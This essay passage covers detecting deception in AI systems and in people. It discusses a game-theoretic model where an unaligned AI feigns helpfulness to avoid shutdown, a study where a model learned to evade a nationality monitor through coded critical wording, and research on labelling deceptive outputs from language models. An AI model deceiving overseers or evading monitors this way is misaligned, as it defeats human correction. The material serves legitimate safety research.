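In their main example, an AI system is aligned with human preferences (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1), with equal probability. The system knows which, but the human does not. The system either helps humans (A = 1) or does not (A = −1). The human sees this and then leaves it running (H = 1) or shuts it down (H = −1). Their utilities are

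U(system) = V·A + 10·H

U(human) = V·H

If the system helped only when it was aligned, the human would do best to shut it down whenever it failed to help. But an unaligned system would then get 1 − 10 = −9 for not helping and −1 + 10 = 9 for helping. So the system helps whether or not it is aligned, the human learns nothing about its alignment from the help it gives, and leaving it running is as good as any other choice. Neither player can do better by changing only their own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

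At such an equilibrium, the system has an incentive to deceive the human about V if three things are true:

1. The system influences the human's decision. That is, it could have followed some worse policy to which the human's best response would have produced a different decision.
2. It would have no such influence if the human could observe V directly.
3. The human's decision differs from the one they would make if they could observe V.

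All three hold in this game. If the system helped only when aligned, the human would shut it down half the time. If the human could see the system's type, they would ignore its behaviour and shut it down exactly when it was unaligned. At the equilibrium, the human never shuts it down.

The definition correctly excludes the rehearsal at the bridge from deception. Tom already knows the planks are rotten, and Ward and colleagues prove that no one can have an incentive to deceive a player about something that player observes.

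The definition does not exclude honest error. Suppose Mara wants Tom to cross a bridge only if it is safe. The bridge is as likely to be sound as rotten, and she repeats the warden's report, which is right nine times out of ten. Tom does best to follow her advice, so she influences his decision. If he could see for himself whether the planks would hold, she would have no influence, and he would decide differently one time in ten. By the definition, Mara therefore has an incentive to deceive Tom, although she wants what he wants and has told him all she knows.

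Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broad, because it depends on whether a player conveys the facts rather than what it believes. It also covers a system that reports the location of a diamond in coordinates too precise for its operator to understand, and one that withholds an intelligence report it has not read. They leave intentional deception to future work. The breadth is useful for a safety guarantee, because a system with no incentive to deceive in this broad sense would not mislead anyone in any of these ways. It is less useful for naming a latent, because it puts the liar and the woman who trusted the warden in the same category. Ward and colleagues do at least give a definition, whereas Starace and colleagues found that 39% of the 18 papers they reviewed on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

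### Misleading by reflex

So far, Mara has had some view about the bridge or some purpose in speaking, but many animals mislead others without either. Smith and colleagues adapt a scheme of levels of deception from the psychologist Robert Mitchell's work on animals.

At the lowest level, deception is passive. A stick insect cannot stop looking like a twig. Conditioned deception is the next level, and it responds to circumstances but needs no thought about anyone's beliefs. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play in the garden. Mitchell separates innate responses like the opossum's from learned ones like the dog's, but Smith and colleagues merge them because they see no clear counterpart to the distinction in AI systems. At the highest level, which they call complex or tactical deception, someone acts because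 of the effect the action will have on another's state of mind. A bluffing poker player would play differently if he had a different view of what his opponent was thinking.

An opossum playing dead is not playing in Bateson's sense, because the predator does not know the death is fake. If the opossum's response is pure instinct, it is not deceiving in the sense defined above either, because it has no goal for what the predator believes.

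A reflex is often hard to tell from a tactic. The dog may be trying to influence what its owner believes, or it may only have learned that whining gets doors opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, that is some evidence of conditioning.

Mara could also be speaking from habit. Suppose she worked for years as a guide on this path and told every nervous walker, "It's sound. Go on over." She now says it whenever someone stops at the bridge, without looking at the planks or thinking about what the walker will believe. In this case she is not lying, acting or sincerely reporting an opinion, and the clip is consistent with this explanation too.

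### The same ambiguity in text

A short video leaves out Mara's history and private thoughts, but adding them might not settle whether she is deceiving anyone. Language models are a good test of whether a fuller record helps, because researchers can read every instruction a model received, run it again and question it afterwards. Smith and colleagues looked for conversations that they could confidently label as deceptive or honest, which testing a deception detector requires. They ran into three problems, each resembling one of the innocent versions of Mara.

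One question is whether the model is following a strategy or a reflex. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The training data rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed.

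The second problem is role-play. MASK, a benchmark for honesty in language models, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President arrives to ask whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues think it looks more like fiction, in which case the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

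To test this, they asked four models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. Three found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write prompts like these, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI researcher. This is suggestive, but the question may have created a suspicion that was absent when a model answered the President.

In the third case, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a plain system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and Gemini then introduced itself as Qwen, which looks like a lie. When they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it generally still claimed to be Qwen. Changing its answer took long interrogation with convincing evidence, or something close to a jailbreak. After the MASK prompts, the same request almost always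 brought Gemini back to its usual identity, and it also worked when the original prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, as the warden changed Mara's belief about the bridge.

The contrast with "Pretend" is good evidence against simple role-play but weaker evidence against lying, because a determined liar would also stick to the story. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that questioning is a reasonable way to find out what a model believes, except when the model is keeping up a lie.

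They trace the problem to the way people normally work out what others think. If we know two out of a creature's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often infer the third. We can usually assume that animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate, so we can infer something about their beliefs from their actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. Similarly, we see what Mara does, but we could infer what she believes only if we knew what she wanted for Tom, and vice versa.

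The distinctions are still meaningful. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. On that view, the liar and the woman who trusted the warden differ in how they would behave in other situations, as the two bomber pilots do.

### Can researchers get around the labels?

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think that all of them fall short.

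One approach is to look for known falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, and to ignore its motives. Such cases are easier to produce, but researchers would still have to find out what the model believes and decide whether lines in a role-play count. Smith and colleagues also suggest that a good detector of known falsehoods would catch every case of strategic deception. This goes too far, because Mary deceived her boyfriend without saying anything false about Valentino. Their partial remedy is to ask follow-up questions and run the detector on the answers. If her boyfriend asked Mary directly whether she had seen Valentino, she would have to admit it, dodge the question or lie.

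Another approach is to use the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If it writes that it means to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But a model may deceive without writing this down, and researchers who relied on written reasoning would label those cases honest. They could then build a detector that responds only to talk about deceiving. In 2025, the most sophisticated known examples of deception by language models still depended on written reasoning, but Smith and colleagues warned that more capable models might not need it.

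Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents in which some claim is true. If the training works, they know what the model believes and can check whether its output contradicts that belief. But the training doesn't always work, especially when the claim is implausible, and to check whether it has, they need the same methods they would use to discover any other belief.

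The fourth suggestion is to study models that act as well as talk, such as coding agents. This looks the most promising, because actions can contradict words. If Mara says the bridge is safe and then walks a mile to the next one, her route is good evidence of what she believes. But in realistic settings any one action has more possible explanations, and much of the misleading behaviour may be reflex.

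Finally, Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector developed on simple cases would work on strategic ones, but they argue that nobody could show this without some clear cases of strategic deception to test it on.

In an appendix they describe a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players play a game in which it sometimes pays to lie, and only one of them has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful, but it may not be detecting lies. In the party game Werewolf, for example, some players are secretly assigned to be werewolves and have to lie about who they are. A detector could help simply by recognizing the werewolves, even when they are telling the truth.

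## The argument that a scene cannot settle which mental state it shows

Smith and colleagues had every word that their models read and wrote, and they still could not confidently say which models were deceiving anyone. An engineer who watches Mara send Tom onto the bridge has only a few seconds of picture and sound. The argument that this is too little has six steps:

1. A renderer, the part of a model that turns latents into a scene, outputs only observable quantities, such as the colours of pixels and the loudness of sounds.
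2. Whether a depicted person is deceiving someone depends on what she believes and what she wants the other person to believe.
3. In some scenes, a person with one set of beliefs and goals would look and sound exactly like a person with another.
4. Such a scene therefore does not settle whether the person is deceiving anyone.
5. Some concepts other than deception would lead the model to generate the same scenes.
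6. If scenes are the only evidence, they therefore do not settle whether the latent encodes deception or one of these rival concepts.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits two or more hypotheses that say different things.

One ambiguous clip is enough to support the conclusion about Mara, but not the one about the latent. A latent for "someone gives a false assurance" and a latent for deception could both easily produce the clip at the bridge, but they might produce different scenes on other runs.

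### What the clip does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence is in. For the hypothesis that Mara is lying, it reads

P(lie | clip) = P(clip | lie) × P(lie) / P(clip)

P(lie), the prior, is the probability that she is lying, as judged before anyone watches the clip. P(clip | lie), the likelihood, is the probability of this exact clip if she were lying. P(clip) is the probability of the clip averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior.

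Suppose an engineer knows only that someone is about to call a rotten bridge sound. She gives a probability of 0.1 to a lie, 0.6 to an honest error and 0.3 to play. Suppose also that the clip is equally likely on all three readings, with likelihood L. Then

P(lie | clip) = 0.1L / (0.1L + 0.6L + 0.3L) = 0.1

L cancels, and the same calculation gives 0.6 for error and 0.3 for play. These are the probabilities she assigned before watching the clip, so it has not reduced her uncertainty.

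These priors are invented, and the engineers at the start of the story would have better ones. They had seen the latent rise during footage of swindlers, so they might have started with a prior of 0.7 for a lie. After the bridge clip, they would still be at 0.7. Their confidence might be reasonable, but it would come entirely from the swindler footage.

The clip still makes it very unlikely that Mara is trying to warn Tom about the planks. A detail more common among liars would also raise the probability of a lie. If a liar were three times as likely as anyone else to glance at the rot before speaking, a glance would raise that probability from 0.1 to 0.25. The detail would have to be nine times as likely among liars to make the odds even.

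Two latents could easily make one clip equally likely, but this is much harder to guarantee for a long series of clips. Suppose each clip is 1.1 times as likely under a latent for deception as under a latent for false assurance. One clip would give the engineers almost no evidence about which latent produced it, but fifty independent clips would favour deception by about 117 to 1. The step from scenes to the latent therefore holds strictly only for rivals that make every scene the model can generate as likely as deception does.

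That helps less than it seems to, because the engineers don't know the ratio. To calculate it, they would need to know how often this model would show a glance at the planks if the latent encoded deception, and how often it would if the latent encoded false assurance. They don't yet know such things about the model, which is why they are looking at scenes.

### Thought bubbles

Captions may seem to be an exception to the claim that a renderer outputs only observable quantities. A cartoonist could show that Mara was lying by drawing a thought bubble above her head with the words "He'll never make it". A model trained on comics might do the same.

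But the bubble is also made of pixels. We know it holds her thoughts because we learned the convention as children, and someone who had never seen a comic might take it for a small cloud. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) explains why adding more to the picture does not remove this problem. He imagines that the drawing of a cube comes to mind with a diagram of how to apply it, such as two cubes joined by lines of projection. He then points out that we can imagine different ways of applying the diagram too.

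A learned symbol can be strong evidence. If the bubbles in a model's scenes had matched the characters' later actions a thousand times, engineers would be right to trust the next one. Their trust would depend on that record, as it would for any verbal description of a latent. Without the record, they couldn't rule out that the model had learned only that villains in comics tend to have unpleasant remarks in their bubbles.

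### The wink

A well-known example, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, illustrates the premise that people in different mental states can look exactly alike. *The Interpretation of Cultures* (Geertz, 1973) describes two boys who rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is signalling to a friend. A third boy makes the same movement to mock the second boy's clumsy wink. If he is unsure of his mimicry, he may first practise at home in front of a mirror. The boy who winked may also have been faking, to make outsiders believe in a conspiracy that didn't exist.

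A camera pointed at the eyelids would record the same movement each time. Geertz calls the difference between a twitch and a wink vast, "however unphotographable". These cases also closely resemble the readings of the clip at the bridge. The parody and the rehearsal are play, the fake wink is deception, and the twitch involves about as little thought as the guide's telling every walker that the bridge is sound.

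Geertz, however, draws a different moral from the story. He holds that culture is public, and that closing one eye counts as a signal because a group of people treat it as one, not because of something hidden in the boy's head. An anthropologist finds out what a wink was by learning the local codes and what the people involved were up to. Much of that is observable, so a wider shot and a longer visit would often give the answer. Geertz also says that the parodist will probably exaggerate the wink and perhaps add a grimace. The example shows that film of an eyelid is ambiguous, but not that all film is.

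The argument requires only some exact matches, though, and we have a particular reason to expect them with lies. A liar tries to look honest, and the better she does it, the closer the scene comes to being equally likely under lying and under honesty. An actor playing a liar tries to look like her. How often liars and actors succeed, and how often a face or a gesture gives them away, is an empirical question.

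### Are mental states patterns of behaviour?

Some philosophers would object that the argument treats Mara's belief as something behind her behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle is often credited with the insight that the mental is importantly related to how people respond to what happens to them. (The entry also argues that Ryle, though usually called a behaviourist, was not one in today's sense.) Daniel Dennett went further. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) ties beliefs to the successful prediction of behaviour, as Smith and colleagues do, and his *Real Patterns* (1991) adds that such predictions can succeed only if the world has some order for them to exploit. On his view, as *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarizes it, what we call beliefs and desires correspond to objective patterns in what a system observably does.

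Even if beliefs are patterns in behaviour, a clip can't settle what a character believes, because those patterns run through many situations and the clip shows only one. Mara would let her own daughter cross if she believed the warden, but would grab the girl by the coat if she were lying. The clip shows neither response, although both would be observable behaviour.

Wittgenstein gives a similar example about learning to read. A beginner pretending to read a memorized text may say the same word as a practised reader, with the same thing going through their minds. A teacher finds out who can read by giving the pupils other words. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word a pupil really read first, because learning to read was a change in how the pupil behaved over many words.

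Dennett's view therefore changes the argument without refuting it. On his view, footage could in principle show what Mara believes, but this clip is too small a sample of what she does and would do. That is more hopeful for the engineers, since they can use the model to generate a larger sample.

### Cats, robots and a man on a slope

Pictures also leave physical facts open. Wittgenstein describes a picture of an old man walking up a steep path with a stick, and asks whether it might have looked the same if he had been sliding downhill in that position. A photograph of a cat is also consistent with a very well-made robot. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, points out in *The Pointers Problem* that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. If pictures underdetermine physical facts too, the engineers might fairly ask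 why they should worry about deception in particular.

Wittgenstein did not find the picture of the old man on the hill puzzling. He adds that a Martian might describe the man as sliding, and that he does not need to explain why we don't. Nyíri (2006), in *Wittgenstein's philosophy of pictures*, complains that the philosopher Jerry Fodor left out this half of the remark when he used it. On Nyíri's reading, many pictures are unambiguous in practice because they have a settled place in how we live. Wittgenstein says we are at most under a "psychological, not a logical, compulsion" to apply a picture in one way, and in the old man's case this compulsion does no harm.

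The ambiguity between a cat and a robot that looks like one does no harm because such robots are so rare. If one in every 100,000 things that look like cats is a robot, a picture that fits both equally well leaves the viewer 99.999% sure of a cat. By the same arithmetic, the engineer at the bridge was left with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. Mistakes and jokes are common, so a system that could not tell them from lies would often be wrong.

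Anyone who doubts that the scene shows a real cat can also ask the model for an X-ray view, which would show any cogs inside it. No comparable view would reveal a belief that the planks are rotten. A perfect rendering of Mara's brain would help only someone who already knew which patterns of activity amount to that belief. Without that knowledge, the engineers would have a second network of unlabelled variables to interpret.

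And cats make no effort to pass for robots, whereas liars work hard to pass for honest people.

### Pointing at two nuts

Even if the engineers learned for certain that Mara was lying, they would still not know which concept the latent encodes. Wittgenstein discusses a closely related difficulty, in which someone points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." The definition is exact, but the learner may suppose that "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. Any definition by pointing can be misunderstood in this way. Saying "This *number* is called 'two'" prevents some of these misunderstandings, but only if the learner already knows what a number is.

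Engineers who clamp a latent and watch the resulting clip are in the learner's position. The clip contains a lie, but it also contains a woman, a bridge, a man who trusts someone, and a danger that only one person knows about, and the latent could encode any of these. In the work on handwritten digits, the experimenters had in effect already said "this number" by supplying labels, but nobody has done so for a latent found in a large unlabelled model.

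Wittgenstein makes a related point with a picture of a boxer in a certain stance, which can be used to show someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood in a particular place. The clip of Mara could likewise serve as a training film for actors or as a warning about strangers. Nyíri quotes an earlier remark of Wittgenstein's that the intention "never resides in the picture itself", since one can always mean a picture in different ways. That remark is about people who use pictures, not people in them, so it can't show that Mara's intention is invisible. It does apply to the engineers, who have to decide which feature of the clip to take as the latent's meaning.

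Hinton and colleagues wrote that the hypothetical world in their definition of a mental state "is what the figure shows". Mara's world may well contain a liar, but a figure would show only the view from the path.

### Evidence from simpler features

Researchers have used feature visualizations to test whether pictures are reliable at least for features that are themselves visible, such as feathers or a dog's head. To make one, they start from random noise and keep adjusting the pixels so that a chosen unit in an image-recognition network becomes more and more active. The result is supposed to show what the unit responds to. This method searches for an input that excites the unit, whereas clamping a latent in a generative model uses the latent to produce an output. In both cases, the viewer has to work out from a picture what the unit or latent stands for.

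In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that people who understand what drives a unit should be able to predict what happens when part of an image is covered. They took units from InceptionV1, a network trained to recognize objects in photographs. For each unit, they chose a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different spot. One square reduced the unit's activity as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

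The experiment had 323 crowdworkers. Most saw nine reference images for the unit before choosing. These were synthetic feature visualizations, natural photographs that strongly activated the unit, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. A control group saw no reference images.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
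| Synthetic feature visualizations | about 67% |
| Natural, mixed or blurred photographs | 66–67% |

The control group beat chance because the question is partly guessable. A simple rule, picking the copy where the square hides less of the main object, scores 63%. So the visualizations helped by only about seven points, and ordinary photographs helped as much. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but scored close to chance on many others.

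The theoretical case is more severe. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, treat a unit as a function f that turns an image x into an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualization reveals the images that activate the unit most and least, along with the two activations. A viewer then uses some method, D, to predict the activation for every other image. They prove that for any unit f and any method D, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same visualization for which

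max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f′max − f′min) / 2

On some image, the viewer's prediction misses by at least half the unit's range. A viewer who ignored the pictures and always guessed the middle of the range would never miss by more than that. The result holds for neural networks in general and for several narrower classes of function. A second theorem shows that the viewer cannot be sure whether a new image will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum.

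Two units can have identical visualizations and still respond very differently to the same image, even when the image is a single grey pixel. One unit's activation jumps to 0.99 as soon as the pixel is slightly lighter than black, then rises slowly to 1. Another's stays below 0.01 until the pixel is almost white, then rises sharply to 1. Both units' visualizations show black as the minimum and white as the maximum, but for a mid-grey pixel, one unit is almost fully on and the other almost fully off.

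This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that units in real networks often behave this way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also built a unit that does. They added a small circuit of six units to InceptionV1, including one trained to tell photographs from synthetic images. The circuit's output unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualization showed a donut. When they made the same change to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy at naming objects fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

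They then checked a network that nobody had tampered with. If a visualization of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as dissimilar to those from cat photographs as the activations from photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. They recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm what a unit does.

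The proof does not carry over directly to a clamped latent, because a scene generated from the top down is not the input that activates the latent most strongly, though a similar gap can arise. In the digit network, Hinton and colleagues first trained one set of weights for both directions. They then separated the weights below the top layers into one set for recognizing images and another for generating them. Later training pulls the two sets towards each other but does not guarantee that they agree on every image. A generated scene shows what the latent produces during generation, so it may not show which inputs activate the latent during recognition, and an alarm meant to go off when the system lies would depend on those inputs.

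Researchers have since made better pictures and better tests. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) matched the pattern of activity that real images produce inside the network, instead of maximizing a unit's activity. This gave clearer pictures with fewer repeated patterns, although all the methods they compared, including their own, struggled with complex spatial arrangements. They also note that when a visualization uses a separate generative model to look realistic, it becomes unclear how much of the picture comes from the network under study and how much from the generator. The engineers at the bridge have the same trouble telling how much of Mara's malice comes from each.

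*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) accepts the published criticisms and notes that a visualization may have to look unnatural to reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant, so making it realistic can hide the problem. The paper recommends using visualizations only to supplement other methods.

The most recent large test, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, began by finding a fault in a popular earlier one. In that test, people saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with nearly uninformative ones. People should have dropped to 50%, but for one network they still got 60% right, apparently by working out what the unit was *not* about. (The experiment with covered patches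 had its own control group, so this fault does not undermine it.)

In the study's own test, participants saw a synthetic image of a feature, nine photographs that activated it and maps of where it was active in each. They then either clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph or described it in words. The analysis covers 377 people and six models. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, participants scored 86 for features from a model trained in the older way on labelled images, and between 71 and about 80 for four newer general-purpose models of the same size. People were most confident when describing features from one of these newer models, DINOv2, but it had the lowest clicking score of all and the least agreement between different people's descriptions. Confidence about what a picture shows is evidently a poor guide to whether someone understands the feature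 behind it, even when the feature is one that people can point to.

### What people value may not be in the picture

Most engineers who look for a deception latent want to use it, perhaps to make a system averse to deceiving people. They could try to do without the latent by showing people scenes and training the system to bring about the ones those people prefer. *The Pointers Problem* explains why this approach has the same problem.

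Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures from different possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In one of them, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. Unless the pictures include it, he will rank that world about as high as an otherwise similar world without it. If he sees mass graves, it will probably be in a picture of a news broadcast, and he will rank that world low. The AI may then learn that he prefers genocides to go unreported.

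He would want the AI to prevent the killing even if he never heard of it. In the language of world models, his values depend on what the latent variables actually are, rather than on his estimates of them. He cares whether other people are happy, not whether they look happy to him, and he may never find out. More pictures would not fully solve this, because some of what he values depends on internal differences between things that look the same. His example is a smiling face that might really be a rictus grin.

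Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures would avoid some of this ambiguity, but people can't foresee all the consequences of an action. Some actions may involve things they have no concept of, just as someone who lived before modern science had no concept of genetic engineering.

The problem in Wentworth's title is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latents that people care about. Sometimes nothing does, as might happen if a person valued the happiness of ghosts. In a comment on the post, Abram Demski argues that nobody should impose a general translation from outside, because people have their own ways of dealing with such discoveries, and that an AI should learn which of these they would endorse on reflection. Deception is more likely than ghosts to correspond to something, since people do deceive each other. But the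 engineers would still have to find out whether anything in the model corresponds to it, and they can't learn that from a ranking of scenes.

Suppose someone scores clips of the bridge for such a system. She cares a lot about whether Mara is lying, but she gives the lie and the honest error the same score because the clips are identical. She gives a low score to any clip where a plank breaks and Tom falls. From her scores, the system could learn to end clips before Tom reaches the middle of the bridge.

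## How much of an intention shows in movement and manner

People are often good at seeing what others intend. A driver slows down for a child who is about to run into the road, and a waiter can usually tell who wants the bill. If behaviour were always as ambiguous as the clip of Mara and Tom, nobody could do this. A critic could add that the clip seems ambiguous only because a few lines of prose describe it. Real footage would show how Mara stands, how quickly she answers and where she looks, and with enough detail, perhaps only one reading would fit. This is a serious objection, and some experiments support it.

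### Boxes and bottles

Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, filmed a person lifting and carrying a box so that only 21 bright patches showed on the screen. Viewers could still see how heavy the box was. In 1983 they had lifters fake the weight, and again showed viewers only the moving patches. Bingham recounts in a later paper that viewers judged the real weight fairly accurately. They could also tell that a lifter meant to mislead them.

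Physics explains much of this. Someone lifting a heavy box has to lean to keep their balance, and acting cannot change that. But a lifter can choose how fast to raise a box, and may raise it slowly to make it look heavy. Runeson and Frykholm therefore did not count speed among the features that reliably reveal weight. Viewers may still rely on it. In *Perception of kinematic characteristics in the motion of lifted weight*, 30 people identified weights from 5 to 25 kilograms by watching the lift alone, but in a further experiment, the speed of the lift influenced viewers most.

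Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, looked for signs of intention in undisguised movements. They filmed 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a glass, and tracked each hand with infrared cameras. A statistical classifier using 16 measurements of the reach correctly identified the intention in 92.3% of the movements.

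Human viewers did much worse. They watched clips that stopped as the fingers touched the bottle, then said whether the person was going to drink or pour. The first group of 18 viewers saw 100 clips typical of one intention or the other and scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second group saw the full set of 256 clips and scored 0.53, which is not reliably better than guessing. The researchers also worked out which features viewers relied on, such as wrist height, and used them to pick 100 new clips that people should find easy. A third group got 67.7% of these right.

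Later results also depend on the clips. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, viewers correctly identified 74% of the reaches to drink and 73% of the reaches to pour. But *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* reports that adults did not distinguish intentions from movement when a more natural scene replaced the usual close-up of an arm.

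Still, the classifier's 92.3% score shows that a film can contain much more information about an intention than people notice. Engineers looking for a latent for "about to drink" might do quite well by generating scenes and measuring how the wrists move.

It is less clear that this would help them with Mara. A hand has to prepare differently to pour from a bottle than to drink from it, so the two intentions affect its movement differently. Mara has to say "It's sound. Go on over" and then stand there whether she is lying or trusts the warden. The two bomber pilots also had to do the same flying. The viewers in the bottle experiment also had an easier task because they knew there were only two possible answers.

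### Jekyll, Hyde and Dr Watson

Jacob and Jeannerod (2005), in *The motor theory of social cognition*, criticized the idea that we read other people's minds by simulating their movements in our own motor system. In their best-known example, as Ansuini (2015) retells it, Dr Watson watches a man take hold of a scalpel and apply it to a human body. If the man is Dr Jekyll, he means to cure a patient, and if he is Mr Hyde, he means to inflict pain. The hand moves the same way in both cases, so by simulating the movement Watson could learn that the man is about to cut, but not why.

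Cavallo and colleagues reply that people widely assume such matches without testing them. This is fair, since the example stipulates that the movements are identical, and a real Mr Hyde might linger over the incision. But their experiment doesn't test the assumption for cases like this one, where Jekyll and Hyde want to make the same cut for different purposes. In practice, Watson would probably look at the rest of the room, where an anaesthetist and a consent form would be better evidence of intention than the angle of the wrist.

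This disagreement reflects an older one about whether we perceive other minds or infer them. Some philosophers hold that we can see a person's joy in her smile, without having to infer it from the shape of her mouth. Runeson and Frykholm's approach to movement is similar in spirit, because on their account a viewer can perceive the causes of a motion in the motion itself. On the more standard view, mental states are unobservable, so we have to infer them from behaviour and background knowledge.

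Jacob (2008) argues in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?* that observers infer intentions. Mirror neurons are brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. According to an influential theory, they let an observer's brain resonate with the agent's and so recover the intention behind a movement. Jacob argues instead that the observer already has some idea of what the agent intends, and the mirror neurons then compute which movement would best carry it out. If this is right, the engineers who had watched swindlers would tend to see a lie at the bridge because they arrived expecting one. Cavallo and colleagues propose a compromise in which context first narrows down the possible intentions, and details of the movement then determine which is most likely.

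The engineers don't need to settle whether viewers perceive mental states directly or infer them. If the liar and the woman who trusts the warden look and sound exactly alike, the same light and sound reach the viewer in both cases. A defender of direct perception could reply that we really see Mara's sincerity when she is sincere, and only seem to see it when she is lying. Even if that is true, a viewer with one clip can't tell which is happening, and with a generated clip there is no real Mara whose sincerity anyone could see. The engineers need to know instead how often liars and honest people do look alike.

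### How well people spot lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 papers in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. A typical message lasted 52 seconds, and usually half of the messages were lies. On average, people were right 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

Most of this small success came from sound. People who saw silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53.0% for sound alone and 54.0% for both together. In experiments that directly compared silent video with written transcripts, people did better with the transcripts.

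Bond and DePaulo warn against dismissing people's ability to detect lies altogether. Measured against how much judges vary, the overall effect is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. Judges also do slightly better when they have seen the speaker before. In experiments that varied this, they were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for other judges. But even the best of 292 groups of judges averaged only 73%.

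People might do badly at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few right ones. Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared these two explanations in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*. The difference matters to the engineers because training could fix only the first problem. The second looks serious, since when researchers pooled the evidence on 158 possible signs of lying, most were unrelated to it and the rest were generally weak.

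### Models that watch people lie

A machine might find signs that people miss, as the classifier did with the bottle. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two collections of video. One has 121 clips of defendants and witnesses in court, labelled by trial outcome, and the other has 320 laboratory recordings of people describing someone they like or dislike, truthfully or not. The researchers gave the clips to general-purpose video models without any examples, and also trained a much simpler neural network on each collection.

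| | Courtroom, picture only | Courtroom, picture and words | Laboratory, picture only | Laboratory, picture and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 52.1% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 63.6% | 50.3% | 52.5% |
| Simple network trained on the collection (words include sound) | 82.1% | 83.5% | 54.1% | 60.4% |

The general models got almost nothing from the picture, partly because they missed a lot of what was in it. In one courtroom clip, a woman nodded repeatedly and made complex movements with both hands, but LLaVA-NeXT-Video reported minimal gestures.

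Of the results here, the trained network's 82.1% best supports the critic who thinks that lies are visible. Miah and colleagues suggest that unrehearsed liars in court give themselves away, while speakers in the laboratory can mask the signs. But the network may have learned something else. The courtroom clips show only 56 speakers, so a network could score well by recognizing people or courtrooms. A guilty verdict also doesn't prove that a particular statement was a lie.

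A better test is whether a detector still works on footage from a new source. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, report a competition that tested this. Of the 18 teams, the winner got 71.4% right and the next two got about 57%. The runner-up's F1 score, which measures how well a detector picks out one of the two classes, was only 7.7 out of 100, so it apparently gave nearly the same answer for every clip. The winning score suggests that some visible or audible signal carries over to new footage, but not nearly enough to settle individual cases.

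Specialized systems keep improving, and *ThinkDeception* (2026), which trains a model to reason step by step about visual and audio cues, reports the best results so far on the standard tests. But *DecepGPT* (2026) warns that models trained on small datasets can learn shortcuts and invent reasons for their verdicts.

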